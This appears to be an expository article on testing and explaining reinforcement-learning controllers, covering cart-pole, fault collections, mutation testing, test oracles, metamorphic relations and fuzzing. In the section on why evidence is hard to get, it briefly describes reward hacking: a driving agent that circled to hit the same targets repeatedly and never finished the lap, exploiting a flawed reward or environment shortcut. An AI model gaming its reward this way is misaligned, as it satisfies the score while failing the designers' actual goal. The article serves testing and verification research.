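# Explaining and Testing Reinforcement-Learning Controllers: What Can Be Verified

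## What a learned controller is and why it is hard to test and explain

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A training program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts the controller so that later scores tend to be higher. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists games, robotics, communication networks and finance among reinforcement learning's successes. An engineer can compare an ordinary control program with its requirements line by line. That isn't possible for a learned controller, because nobody wrote its rules, so evidence about it has to come from running it, from mathematics, or from explanations that people construct afterwards.

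### States, actions and rewards

The standard small example is cart-pole, a balancing task that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in an early paper on learning control. Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice environments, includes a version called *Cart Pole*, in which a pole stands on a free hinge on top of a cart that rolls along a frictionless track. At every step, the controller receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. All four inputs start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole begins almost upright and still. The episode ends in failure if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle. Otherwise it ends after 500 steps. Every step earns a reward of +1.

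Researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states (for cart-pole, all combinations of the four numbers), a set of actions, a transition function P(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In cart-pole, the transition function is the physics of the cart and the pole. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. This is why the state includes the two velocities. A pole leaning at 3 degrees may be rising or falling, and the angle alone doesn't show which. Many real controllers receive only part of the state, which researchers call an observation.

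Training aims at a high return, the sum of all rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

With γ = 0.99, a cart-pole episode that lasts all 500 steps has a return of about 99.3, and one in which the pole falls at step 250 has a return of about 91.9. The returns differ by less than 10%, even though the first run succeeded and the second failed.

A policy, written π, maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The value function V^π(s) is the return to expect on average when an episode starts in state s and follows π from there. It satisfies an equation that links each state to its successors:

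V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V^π(s′)]

The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to, averaged over the possibilities. A state in which the pole is upright and still has a high value, while one in which the pole is at 11 degrees and falling fast has a low value whichever way the cart moves. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

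Some training methods learn Q and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the classic example, nudges its estimate after every step, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, and the bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. Other methods adjust the policy directly. For problems much larger than toy examples, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values or represents the policy.

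### Training and use

During training, the network's parameters keep changing, and the program deliberately tries seemingly inferior actions to check whether they are worse. Both processes can stop after release. A frozen controller keeps the parameters it had at one chosen moment, while a continually learning controller keeps updating them as it operates, so its test results may apply only to an earlier version.

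Scores from training are poor evidence of how a controller performs, even once it is frozen. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) separates evaluation from training because training episodes may make a controller look better than it is. The study froze landing controllers at points between 1 million and 10 million simulation steps and counted only episodes generated after each freeze.

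### Tests, faults and failures

A tester of ordinary software supplies an input and checks the output. It is harder to test a learned controller by supplying a state and checking the action, because a single action, such as a push to the left, is rarely right or wrong by itself. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) therefore defines a test case as a starting configuration of the environment, with no changes by the tester once the controller has taken its first action. In cart-pole, a test case is four numbers and its outcome is an entire episode.

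If the environment has random events, the starting state s₀ alone does not determine what happens. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a key that fixes all the simulator's random numbers, so that a test case is a pair x = (s₀, key). Running policy π from x gives a trajectory τ, the full record of states, actions and rewards. A test oracle then maps the trajectory to pass or fail. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a testing tool, gives the example of a spaceship that starts at high altitude with little fuel, where the oracle checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. Choosing a good oracle is a separate problem, which the next section covers.

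A failure is behaviour in an episode that breaks a stated requirement. A fault is a defect in the training code, the settings or the learned policy. One fault can produce thousands of failures, or none in the episodes tested. Failures can also occur without a fault. For example, no controller can save a pole that starts at 11.9 degrees and is falling fast. Betten and colleagues keep a test only if at least one policy out of a set has passed it. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, similarly count a failure only when a second, independently trained policy succeeds from the same start. Both filters are cautious, so they also discard any start that a better controller could have handled but the available ones could not.

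Coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. For ordinary programs, the usual measure is the share of lines or branches that ran. This measure means little for a learned controller, because a single episode runs nearly every line of the code that evaluates the network, and the behaviour lies in the network's weights. Testers have to measure coverage in other ways, for instance by the variety of states visited or behaviours provoked.

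### Why the evidence is hard to get

A reward does not fully specify what a designer wants a controller to do. Cart-pole's reward counts steps and has no term for smooth motion or for anything after step 500. A controller that lets the cart drift 2.3 units to one side over those 500 steps gets the full reward, even though the cart would leave the track soon afterwards. Gymnasium also offers a version that gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the episode fails. Without discounting, this version scores a fall at step 10 the same as a fall at step 490, whereas the first version scores them 480 points apart.

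In cart-pole the mismatch is mild. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a driving agent that was rewarded for hitting targets along a course. It learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward itself is flawed. In the other, the reward is reasonable but bugs or gaps in the training environment allow a shortcut. It matters which one a tester has found, because the fix is to change the reward in the first case and to repair the environment in the second.

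Behaviour alone may not show whether a fault lies in the reward or in the learning. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, uses a small grid with pits. When the authors set the reward for falling into a pit to +20, falling in became the best policy under that reward, and Q-learning found it with all ten random seeds. With a pit reward of +5, the agent also headed for the pit, but because it had not learned well enough. Falling in was the best policy only when the pit reward was above about 7.8. The authors at first blamed the reward in the +5 case too. They could tell the two cases apart because the grid was small enough to compute the best policy exactly, which is seldom possible outside a classroom.

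Small errors can compound, because a slightly wrong push changes the state on which the controller bases its next decision. Suppose every step adds an error ε to the state and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After T steps the total is ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1). With L = 1.02, the total is about 312ε after 100 steps and about a million ε after 500, though the pole would have fallen long before then. With L = 0.98, it never exceeds 50ε. An upright pole left to itself has L above 1, and a good controller brings L below 1. Whether errors die out therefore depends on the closed loop of controller and pole, and inspecting the network alone is not enough to tell. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the same point about safety: a policy can withstand disturbances at every single step and still violate a safety requirement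 over a long run. Accumulated errors can also carry the system into states that were rare in training, where the controller's choices were corrected least.

Learned controllers are also hard to test because they have so many possible starts. The three controllers that Kang and colleagues tested show how quickly that number grows. Trying 100 values for each of cart-pole's four starting numbers makes 100 million starts, which would take about 28 hours at a thousand episodes per second. That is tedious but possible. A simulated two-legged walking robot, another common benchmark, has a starting configuration of 15 numbers, mostly to do with the terrain. Trying 100 values for each makes 10³⁰ starts, which would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years at the same rate.

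| Environment | Numbers in a starting configuration | Grid with 100 values each | Weights in the network | What counts as failure | Failures in 1,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (rock an underpowered car out of a valley) | 2 | 10⁴ | 134,000 | Hilltop not reached in 200 steps | 1.1% |
| Bipedal walker | 15 | 10³⁰ | 690,000 | Robot falls within 300 steps | 1.6% |
| CARLA (driving simulator) | 66 | 10¹³² | 1.5 million | Collision, or destination not reached in 200 steps | 7.2% |

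Testing a grid of starting states can also miss failures that lie between its points. Lin and colleagues mapped the failing starts for several controllers and found both solid blocks and isolated points. A coarse grid will probably hit a block but miss an isolated point. Testers also can't assume that a controller that passes the hardest starts will pass the rest. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work by Eniser and co-workers in which an agent passed a difficult test and failed an easier one.

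Repeating the training produces a different controller, because the initial weights and much of the exploration are random. A small early difference leads to different actions, which produce different data and so different updates. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that changing only the random seed can yield a completely different learning curve. The return also rises and falls within a single training run, so the controller's performance also depends on when its weights are frozen.

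Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that training runs with similar returns can differ in how they act and how they fail. This makes debugging unreliable, because an apparent improvement after a change to the reward may be only the luck of a new run. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies for inserting a peg, some of which learned to turn the peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real robot, where the timing is less exact. The team trained several policies from different seeds, added noise to their actions, and kept the one that performed best with the noise.

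Hussing and colleagues propose a training method that addresses the cause of divergence between training runs. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced that divergence by up to a factor of a hundred and the variance in return by about half. Even so, test results from one run still can't be assumed to hold for another.

The network has no readable rules. An engineer might balance the pole with a one-line program that pushes the cart in the direction the pole is falling. Anyone reading that line can see that it ignores the cart's position, so the cart may run off the end of the track. A trained network could have the same weakness, but no single weight would show it. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, describe this as a shift from hand-coded to learned logic. They add that most work on verifying neural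 networks had dealt with single calls, such as classifying one image, rather than chains of decisions.

Finally, any update may invalidate earlier evidence. The controller uses the same weights in every state, so an update that corrects the action in one state can change the action in another. When Kang and colleagues retrained controllers on the failures they had found, they held out the 1,000 random starts and reran them, partly to count regressions, which are starts that the old controller passed and the new one failed. An update may break nothing, but confirming this requires repeating the tests or proving a bound on how far the behaviour has moved.

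### Four objects of verification

"The controller has been verified" can refer to four different things, and a result about one of them seldom carries over to the rest.

The training program is ordinary software and can have bugs. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, focus on hidden bugs, which raise no error message, and consider them more threatening than bugs that stop the program. Evidence that the training program is correct shows that it carries out the intended algorithm, but the resulting policy can still be bad, as it was for the pit-seeking agent with the +20 reward, whose training program worked correctly.

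By itself, the frozen controller is a fixed function from observations to actions. Marzari and colleagues use a robot that steers by laser distance sensors to illustrate a property one can check. When an obstacle is straight ahead and the sensor readings may be off by a bounded amount, the network should never select "forward" for any reading within that bound. Proving this requires no model of the environment, but the proof doesn't show whether the left turn that the network selects instead leads into a wall three steps later.

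Ruling out a collision with the wall requires examining the controller together with a model of its environment. The property then covers whole trajectories, requiring that the system never enter an unsafe state from any start in a given set. This is closer to what people usually mean by safety, but checking it takes much more computation. The result also holds only as far as the model matches reality, a gap measured in a later section.

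The deployed system includes the real sensors and processor, the surrounding software, any component that overrides the controller, and the people who operate it. Such an override can keep the system safe even when the controller is poor. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey, recommends separating the properties of the policy network from the closed-loop properties of the whole spacecraft, and it grades studies by how near they come to real flight. The levels, from lowest to highest, are simplified simulations, detailed simulations of the dynamics, large batches of randomised runs, tests on the flight processor, closed-loop tests with real hardware, physical testbeds, and trials in orbit. Running the policy on a flight processor against simulated dynamics demonstrates that it executes in a closed loop, but the survey does not count this as validation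 in orbit.

Most published testing sits towards the simple end of that scale. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025. The field is small and young, with 57% of those papers appearing in 2023 and 2024. They deal mainly with single agents, robustness and safety, and the review finds too little testing for fairness and for generalisation to new conditions. It lists the lack of validation in real applications as one of eleven gaps, and the reliance on simple tasks as one of the field's main challenges. In the review's tally of environments, which Lin and colleagues reproduce, cart-pole appears in 12 papers, mountain car in 8 and the CARLA driving simulator in 4. Given enough time, a tester could nearly search cart-pole's space by brute force, so a testing method's success there is weak evidence that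 it would work in a space of 66 numbers.

### What an explanation may explain

Explanation has a larger literature. Saulières's review covers more than 250 papers, but the two reviews used different inclusion rules, so their counts are not a fair measure of effort. The term "explanation" also covers answers to quite different questions.

One question is why the controller took a particular action. For cart-pole, an answer might be that it pushed left because the pole was falling to the left, and that the cart's position made no difference. Another question is what the controller does in general, which might be answered with a short set of rules or a selection of typical episodes. Saulières distinguishes explanations of a single action, a particular sequence of steps, and the whole policy. For a sequence, the reader may want to know which moment decided the outcome. An accurate explanation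 of one push can leave the general pattern unclear, and a summary of the whole policy can be right about nearly all states but wrong about the one in which the pole fell.

The remaining question is how training produced the behaviour. If a cart-pole controller always drifts to the right, the cause might be the reward, a bug, or a run of lucky early episodes on that side of the track. Cheng and colleagues describe methods that estimate how the policy would have changed if certain episodes had carried more weight or been missing. The direct check would be to retrain without those episodes. But removing them changes the controller's later actions and therefore the data it collects, so the new controller may differ from the old one for reasons that have little to do with the removed episodes.

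## Faults in reinforcement-learning programs and how a test recognises failure

Researchers know about faults in reinforcement-learning programs mainly from developers who asked for help in public. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) reviewed 329 questions with an accepted answer on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and 432 closed issues on the GitHub pages of four reinforcement-learning toolkits. Of these 761 cases, they excluded any that weren't about fixing a bug, came from a bug in the toolkit itself, were ordinary programming mistakes, or had a cause they couldn't establish. They derived 27 labelled faults of 11 types from the 47 bugs that remained.

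They then asked 210 developers and researchers whether they had encountered these faults, and 19 replied. Each type had been encountered by at least 37% of respondents. The most common complaints were about exploration, which means trying seemingly inferior actions during training. 89% of respondents had seen a program that left it out, and 63% called that fault both serious and hard to fix. The list did not cover how a task is formulated, including its reward, which three respondents brought up.

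A larger collection, in *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), does include faults in the reward. It draws on 2,787 posts, 1,667 from the Stack Exchange family of help sites and 1,120 from GitHub, and focuses on developers who use a ready-made training algorithm rather than write their own. It lists 48 types of fault in eight groups, one of which concerns the reward.

Two people labelled each post. Their agreement averaged 0.546 before they discussed their differences and 0.926 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The first score is below 0.667, the minimum usually recommended for accepting data, so another team that started from the same posts might well draw up a different list.

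### Some faults in detail

In one of the Stack Overflow cases, a developer used DQN (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) for cart-pole. The program always took the action with the highest estimate, so it never tried actions whose estimates were wrongly low. Its score improved for a while and then stayed mediocre. The accepted answer was to take a random action with a probability that starts at 1 and halves every 30 episodes.

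Wrong termination flags are less obvious. Q-learning moves its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When the pole falls there is no next state, so the target should be the reward alone, which is 1. If the program fails to flag the end of the episode, it adds 0.99 times whatever value the network assigns to a fallen pole. If the network values fallen poles like the states just before them, every estimate drifts towards 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and falling appears to carry no penalty. The opposite mistake is to treat the time limit at step 500 as a fall, which teaches the controller that a perfectly balanced pole can suddenly stop earning reward.

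Experienced programmers make such mistakes too. In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of training algorithms, code shared by two of the algorithms once stored the end-of-episode flag of the wrong step. The bug raised no error message. Zhang and colleagues found the correction in the library's history.

Faults can also arise after training. Some methods produce a policy that should always take its best action when deployed. If a developer leaves random exploration switched on, the program will behave worse even though the network is good. Testing the network with exploration off would not reveal the problem.

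Some faults can be found in the code without running it. Nikanjam and colleagues built a checker, DRLinter, that turns a DQN program into a graph of its parts and searches it for patterns such as a missing exploration step. It found the fault in all 15 programs where the team had planted one. On six faulty programs from Stack Overflow, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. It handles only DQN programs written with two particular libraries.

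### What the collections miss

These collections include a fault only if somebody noticed it and wrote about it and, on the help sites, only if somebody also answered. Nikanjam and colleagues began with 2,072 Stack Overflow questions and dropped 1,743 that had no accepted answer. They read 207 of the dropped questions and found that 27% concerned implementation problems. Thomas and colleagues searched GitHub only for projects that use Stable-Baselines3, and they discarded help-site questions with "how" in the title. Faults in a company's private code appear only if an employee asked about them in public.

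The bigger gap in the lists is probably faults without a noticeable symptom, because a developer whose controller scores slightly lower than it could has nothing to report. The lists therefore show that the faults they include happen, but they are a poor guide to how often.

Many of the 48 types are also matters of degree, such as a "suboptimal" discount factor or exploration rate. No clear line separates such a fault from a setting that someone could have tuned better.

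### Planting faults to measure a set of tests

In mutation testing, a tester plants copies of known faults in a program and checks whether the tests detect them. A program with a planted fault is called a mutant. Tests that can't distinguish mutants from the original would probably miss similar accidental faults.

Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of mutation from their list and built eight of them into a tool, also called μPRL. Examples are cutting training short, changing the discount factor and delaying the start of learning. The tool inserts the fault before training, so the faulty program produces its own controller. To account for chance in training, it trains ten originals and ten mutants, using the same ten random seeds for both groups. The original and mutant that share a seed also train on the same sequence of starting configurations.

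Both controllers in the pair then run the tests, and the tool compares their failures with Fisher's exact test. This test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both controllers were equally likely to fail. The tool counts the mutant as detected if this probability is below 0.05 and the mutant failed more often. Suppose the original fails 2 tests out of 50. If the mutant fails 9, the probability is 0.051 and the mutant goes undetected. If it fails 10, the probability is 0.028 and it is detected. Small sets of tests will therefore miss mutants that fail several times as often as the original.

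The mutation score is the share of pairs in which the tests detected the mutant, averaged over the kinds of mutation. Pairs in which the original failed more often don't count. To keep mutants from distorting the score, the tool also reruns each pair on the starts from training. It drops a mutant if even those starts can't distinguish it from the original, or if it fails on more than 90% of the starts that the original handled.

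To check that the score means something, Thomas and colleagues built one weak set of tests and one strong one. For the weak set, they ran the original on 200 random starts and kept the 50 on which it had stayed furthest from failure. For the strong set, they trained a neural network to predict each mutant's failures and used it to pick 100 promising starts. A useful collection of mutants should give the strong tests a much higher score. Sensitivity measures the gap:

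sensitivity = (strong score − weak score) / strong score

The team also ran both sets of tests on the mutants from RLMutation, an earlier tool that Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*. PPO, SAC and TQC in the table are common training algorithms, like DQN. The sensitivities are averages over kinds of mutation, so they can't be calculated exactly from the two scores beside them.

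| Task and training algorithm | Weak tests' score | Strong tests' score | Sensitivity | Sensitivity with RLMutation's mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Cart-pole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Parking a car, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | not run |
| Parking a car, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.96 | not run |
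| Humanoid robot, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | not run |
| Humanoid robot, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | not run |

RLMutation's mutants hardly separate the two sets of tests, mostly because even the weak tests detected at least 83% of them. μPRL's mutants separate the two sets better on every shared task, though cart-pole is again a poor task for distinguishing good tests from bad ones.

Some of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up. The strong set had twice as many tests as the weak one, which by itself makes a significant difference easier to find. Its failure predictor had also been trained on the mutant it was meant to detect, which is impossible when the fault is unknown. The two tools' results are also based on different rules for what counts as detection. On the humanoid robot, sensitivity was perfect even though the strong tests detected only 17% of the mutants and the weak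 tests detected none.

The choice of detection rule strongly affects which faults a test catches, as Tambon and colleagues showed using 20 healthy and 20 faulty agents per setting. A simple rule compares pairs of faulty and healthy agents, and counts the fault as detected if the faulty agent's average reward is below 0.9 times the healthy agent's in at least 80% of the pairs. When they added noise to the rewards of cart-pole agents trained with the A2C algorithm, only 25% of the pairs fell below that threshold, so the rule missed the fault. A statistical comparison of all the agents' rewards detected it.

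They also introduced the fault explained above, a missing end-of-episode signal. On cart-pole, it brought every DQN pair below the ratio, but only 5% of the PPO pairs. With PPO, neither the ratio nor the comparison of rewards detected the fault. A check of whether healthy agents differed more from faulty agents than from one another did detect it.

A high mutation score shows that a set of tests can detect changes to the original program. If the original has a fault that all its mutants share, comparing it with any of them will not reveal the fault.

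### Safety conditions and second policies

Every count of failures so far has relied on a test oracle. The simplest kind is a safety condition, such as cart-pole's limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position. *Gimitest* describes a tool that makes such conditions easy to add. Nearly every simulator has one command that resets an episode and another that advances it by a step. The tool wraps both, so a tester can insert checks before and after each. In a demonstration, its developers applied various initial forces to a lunar lander and counted a failure whenever it crashed or flew out of view. They had not tried the tool with simulators from other suppliers, such as CARLA, and it could not yet run tests in parallel.

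A safety condition is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it does not distinguish a pole that wobbles at 11.9 degrees for the whole episode from one that stands still. Thomas and colleagues needed a finer measure to rank their starting states. At every step, they calculated how far the cart and the pole each were from their limits, as fractions, and kept the smaller value. The lowest value in an episode shows how close it came to failure.

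A safety condition also counts failures as the controller's fault when no controller could have survived from that start. To exclude these, Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second policy succeeds from the same start. That success proves the start was survivable only if any random events were the same in both runs. Policies trained on the same reward in the same simulator may also share many failures, and this oracle misses all the shared ones.

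Another way to use several policies is to compare their outputs directly and treat disagreement as a sign of error. DeepXplore does this for networks that take images as input. Disagreement between controllers is harder to interpret, because two different actions in the same state may both be acceptable.

### Reward thresholds

A tester can also fail any episode or controller whose total reward is below some threshold. This needs no new definition of failure and works for any task that has a reward, but any error in the reward carries over to the test. For example, the grid agent that earned +20 for falling into a pit would score highly and pass.

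Even with a sound reward, the tester has to choose a threshold for passing. Healthy DQN agents in Tambon and colleagues' study averaged 414 out of a possible 500 on cart-pole, with a standard deviation of 143. A threshold of 450 would fail many agents from a correct program, while one of 250 would pass agents whose program has a serious fault.

### Human judgement

Zhang and colleagues use an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a pivot, to show why experts may disagree. Controller A steadies the pole in 10 seconds on average and controller B in 15. In the worst case, the pole swings 15 degrees past upright under A but only 5 under B. Neither controller is incorrect, and we cannot tell from these figures whether the program that trained either one has a bug.

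They then tested how well people could identify buggy training programs from recorded runs. They took 112 versions of three programs, half of them with bugs, and used each version to train controllers three times on mountain car and three times on the pendulum. Three people with computing degrees received the 672 recorded runs and marked any that reached what they considered a faulty state. A version counted as buggy if any of its six runs was marked. The judges flagged 38 of the 56 buggy versions and 38 of the 56 correct ones, an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

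The rule for combining the marks explains part of this. If a judge wrongly marks 17% of runs, and the errors are independent, about 68% of correct programs will have at least one of their six runs marked, which is the rate in the experiment. Some of the marks may not have been errors, because a correct program sometimes trains a bad controller. In those cases the judge was right about the run, but the verdict on the program was still wrong.

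*Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared human judges with an automatic oracle that invents a policy, rewards the learner for following it, and checks that the learner complies more as training goes on. The human judges performed well in simple settings, but the automatic oracle was better in complex ones.

### Metamorphic relations

A tester who can't tell whether one output is right may still know how two outputs should be related. Chen and co-workers proposed the idea for ordinary software, and *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, illustrates it with sin(x) = sin(π − x). If the tester doesn't know the sine of 1.3, they can still compute sin(1.3) and sin(π − 1.3) and report a bug if the results differ. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. Satisfying it is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, since a program that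 returns 0 for every input also satisfies the sine relation.

A natural relation for controllers is that a policy that solves a task should also solve an easier version of it. *Gimitest* applies this to cart-pole, following a method by Eniser and co-workers. The test takes a starting state from which the policy succeeds, reduces the pole's angle and runs the policy again. A failure on the second run counts as a bug, and the authors found over 100.

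The relation is reliable only if the tester correctly judges which starts are easier. For example, a pole leaning 3 degrees to the right may be swinging back to the left at just the speed that will bring it to rest upright. With the same speed and a lean of only 1 degree, it would swing past upright and fall to the left, so reducing the angle alone makes this start harder. A violation is good evidence of a weakness only if the tester has ruled out such cases.

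Relations based on symmetry are easier to defend. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) record a policy's episodes and extract short rules that match at least 90% of its choices, for example that Pac-Man avoids going north when there is a wall and no food in that direction. They then rotate the rule to the east, south and west, and run the policy again while forcing it to obey all four versions. If its reward rises significantly, the policy had learned something useful for one direction and failed to apply it to the others. The developer can see from the rule where the weakness lies.

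They tested this in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the symmetrical rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of the randomly generated ones. The driving results were less clear, with random rules exposing more weaknesses than symmetrical ones in three of the five tasks. On the plain highway task, only 5% of the symmetrical rule sets exposed any, and some of those will be due to chance because the significance level was 5%.

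Enforcing the best rules permanently also raised the average reward, from 1,590 to 2,014 in the largest Pac-Man level, where doubling the training time had brought no gain. This suggests that at least some of the weaknesses are real. But the method counts a weakness only when the reward improves, so it can't find behaviour that the reward wrongly favours.

### Metamorphic tests of robot models

The newest use of these relations is in testing vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train these models mostly on demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but testing them raises the same problem. The standard check for "pick the apple" is whether the robot ends up holding the apple, so a robot that knocks over everything else on the table still passes.

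Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, compare the paths of the robot's hand in two runs. They measure the gap between paths with the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, neither ever turning back. Three of their relations require the gap to stay below a tolerance δ:

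- replacing the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick"
- adding an object far from the target
- changing the lighting slightly

Two others require the path to change. If the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple", the gap should exceed δ. If the apple moves by a distance d, the gap should be between αd and βd. The tester sets α and β so that the robot fails if it ignores the move or overreacts to it.

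None of this requires a definition of success for each task, so Valle and colleagues could use the same five relations to test five models on two simulated robots and four tasks, across 9,320 pairs of runs. The relations detected several kinds of failure besides unfinished tasks, but the researchers still recommend combining them with checks of success and choosing the tolerances carefully.

A robot that never moves satisfies the first three relations, and one that flails about satisfies "don't pick the apple". But a robot that reaches the apple by a different, equally good route breaks a relation without doing anything wrong. These models also behave differently from run to run, so a strict tolerance produces false alarms and a loose one misses real changes.

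### Testing training software on problems with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 automatic oracle runs the training program on easy problems for which a good controller is already known, and checks whether the program learns a similar one. This avoids having to judge behaviour on a difficult task.

The check uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If one exists, the system must settle at the target, much as a swing comes to rest when friction drains its energy. Engineers mostly use Lyapunov functions to prove that a controller is stable, which a later section covers, but here the functions supply test problems.

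In a simple example, a system's state is a single number x, and an action u changes it to 1.2x + u. With no action, the state grows by 20% at every step. The controller u = −0.7x changes the state to 0.5x instead, so the function V = (4/3)x² falls to a quarter of its value at every step. With the weaker controller u = −0.1x, the state becomes 1.1x and V rises by 21%. Checking whether V falls is enough to distinguish the two controllers.

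The oracle does the same with two-number states, in three steps.

1. It generates 20 random linear systems, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), each with a known stabilising controller u = −Kx. For each it solves the Lyapunov equation ÃᵀPÃ − P + Q = 0, where Ã = A − BK and Q can be the identity matrix. The solution P gives the function V(x) = xᵀPx. (In the one-number example, the equation is 0.25P − P + 1 = 0, so P = 4/3.)
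2. It turns each system into a training environment with the reward exp(−V(x)) + α exp(−‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The reward is highest at the target. A correct training program should therefore learn a controller that brings V down.
3. It runs the training program on all 20 environments. For each resulting controller, it draws 800 random states, applies one action in each and counts how often V falls. A controller passes if V falls in at least a share ϑ of the states. The oracle labels the program buggy if fewer than a share θ of the controllers pass.

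With ϑ = 95% and θ = 75%, for example, V has to decrease in 760 of the 800 states for at least 15 of the 20 controllers.

Zhang and colleagues tried 15 combinations of the two thresholds on the same 112 programs that the human judges had assessed. On average, 94.6% of the programs that the oracle labelled buggy were buggy (its precision), but it found only 55.7% of the buggy programs (its recall), so a program that passed could easily have a bug.

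| Oracle | Buggy programs found (of 56) | False alarms (of 56 correct programs) |
|---|---|---|
| ϑ = 100%, θ = 75% | 45 | 15 |
| ϑ = 97.5%, θ = 75% | 36 | 2 |
| ϑ = 95%, θ = 75% | 34 | 0 |
| ϑ = 90%, θ = 25% | 20 | 0 |
| Human judges | 38 | 38 |

The precision needs careful interpretation because the 56 correct programs were copies of only three, the library's versions of A2C, PPO and an algorithm called TD3, with irrelevant instructions added. All 15 false alarms at the strictest setting came from copies of TD3, so in effect the oracle misjudged one program out of three. Half of the sample was also buggy, more than most developers would expect of their own code. If only one program in ten had a bug, just over half of the alarms would be right at the average rates of detection and false alarm. The values of ϑ and θ also matter a great deal, but Zhang and colleagues leave open how to choose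 them for a new program.

The oracle relies on the conjecture that a correct program will learn to decrease V nearly everywhere. A correct program might need more training than the test allows. It might also learn a stable controller under which this particular V rises for a step or two on the way to the target.

Some of the bugs the test misses may do little harm on such small problems. Others are in code that the test never runs. The linear systems have states of two numbers and continuous actions, so the test would not catch a bug in the handling of camera images or of discrete actions, such as the choice between left and right in cart-pole.

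## Searching simulations for failures

Once a test oracle can recognise a failure, a tester needs to find starting states that lead to one. The simplest method is random testing, in which the tester draws a starting state at random, runs the episode, applies the oracle and repeats. If a share p of all starting states lead to failure, the first failure takes 1/p episodes on average. Lin and colleagues tested a cart-pole controller that failed from 226 of 100,000 random starting states. At that rate, the first failure should take about 442 episodes on average, and their 20 searches took an average of 492.

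Random testing takes a long time when failures are rare and the simulator is slow. If one start in a million leads to a failure and each episode takes 30 seconds, finding the first failure would take almost a year on average. Guided methods are designed to find failures sooner by using the results of earlier episodes.

### How MDPFuzz works

Fuzzing began as a way to test ordinary software. A fuzzer makes small random changes to existing inputs, runs the program on the results and keeps the promising ones for further changes. Pang and co-workers adapted this to controllers in 2022 with a tool called MDPFuzz. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, set out its algorithm:

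1. Fill a pool with random starts. Run each start twice, the second time with a slight nudge, and record its sensitivity, which is the absolute difference between the two total rewards.
2. Pick a start from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. If the pool held three starts with sensitivities of 10, 30 and 60, their chances would be 10%, 30% and 60%.
3. Change the chosen start slightly and run an episode from it. If the episode fails, save the new start as a failure.
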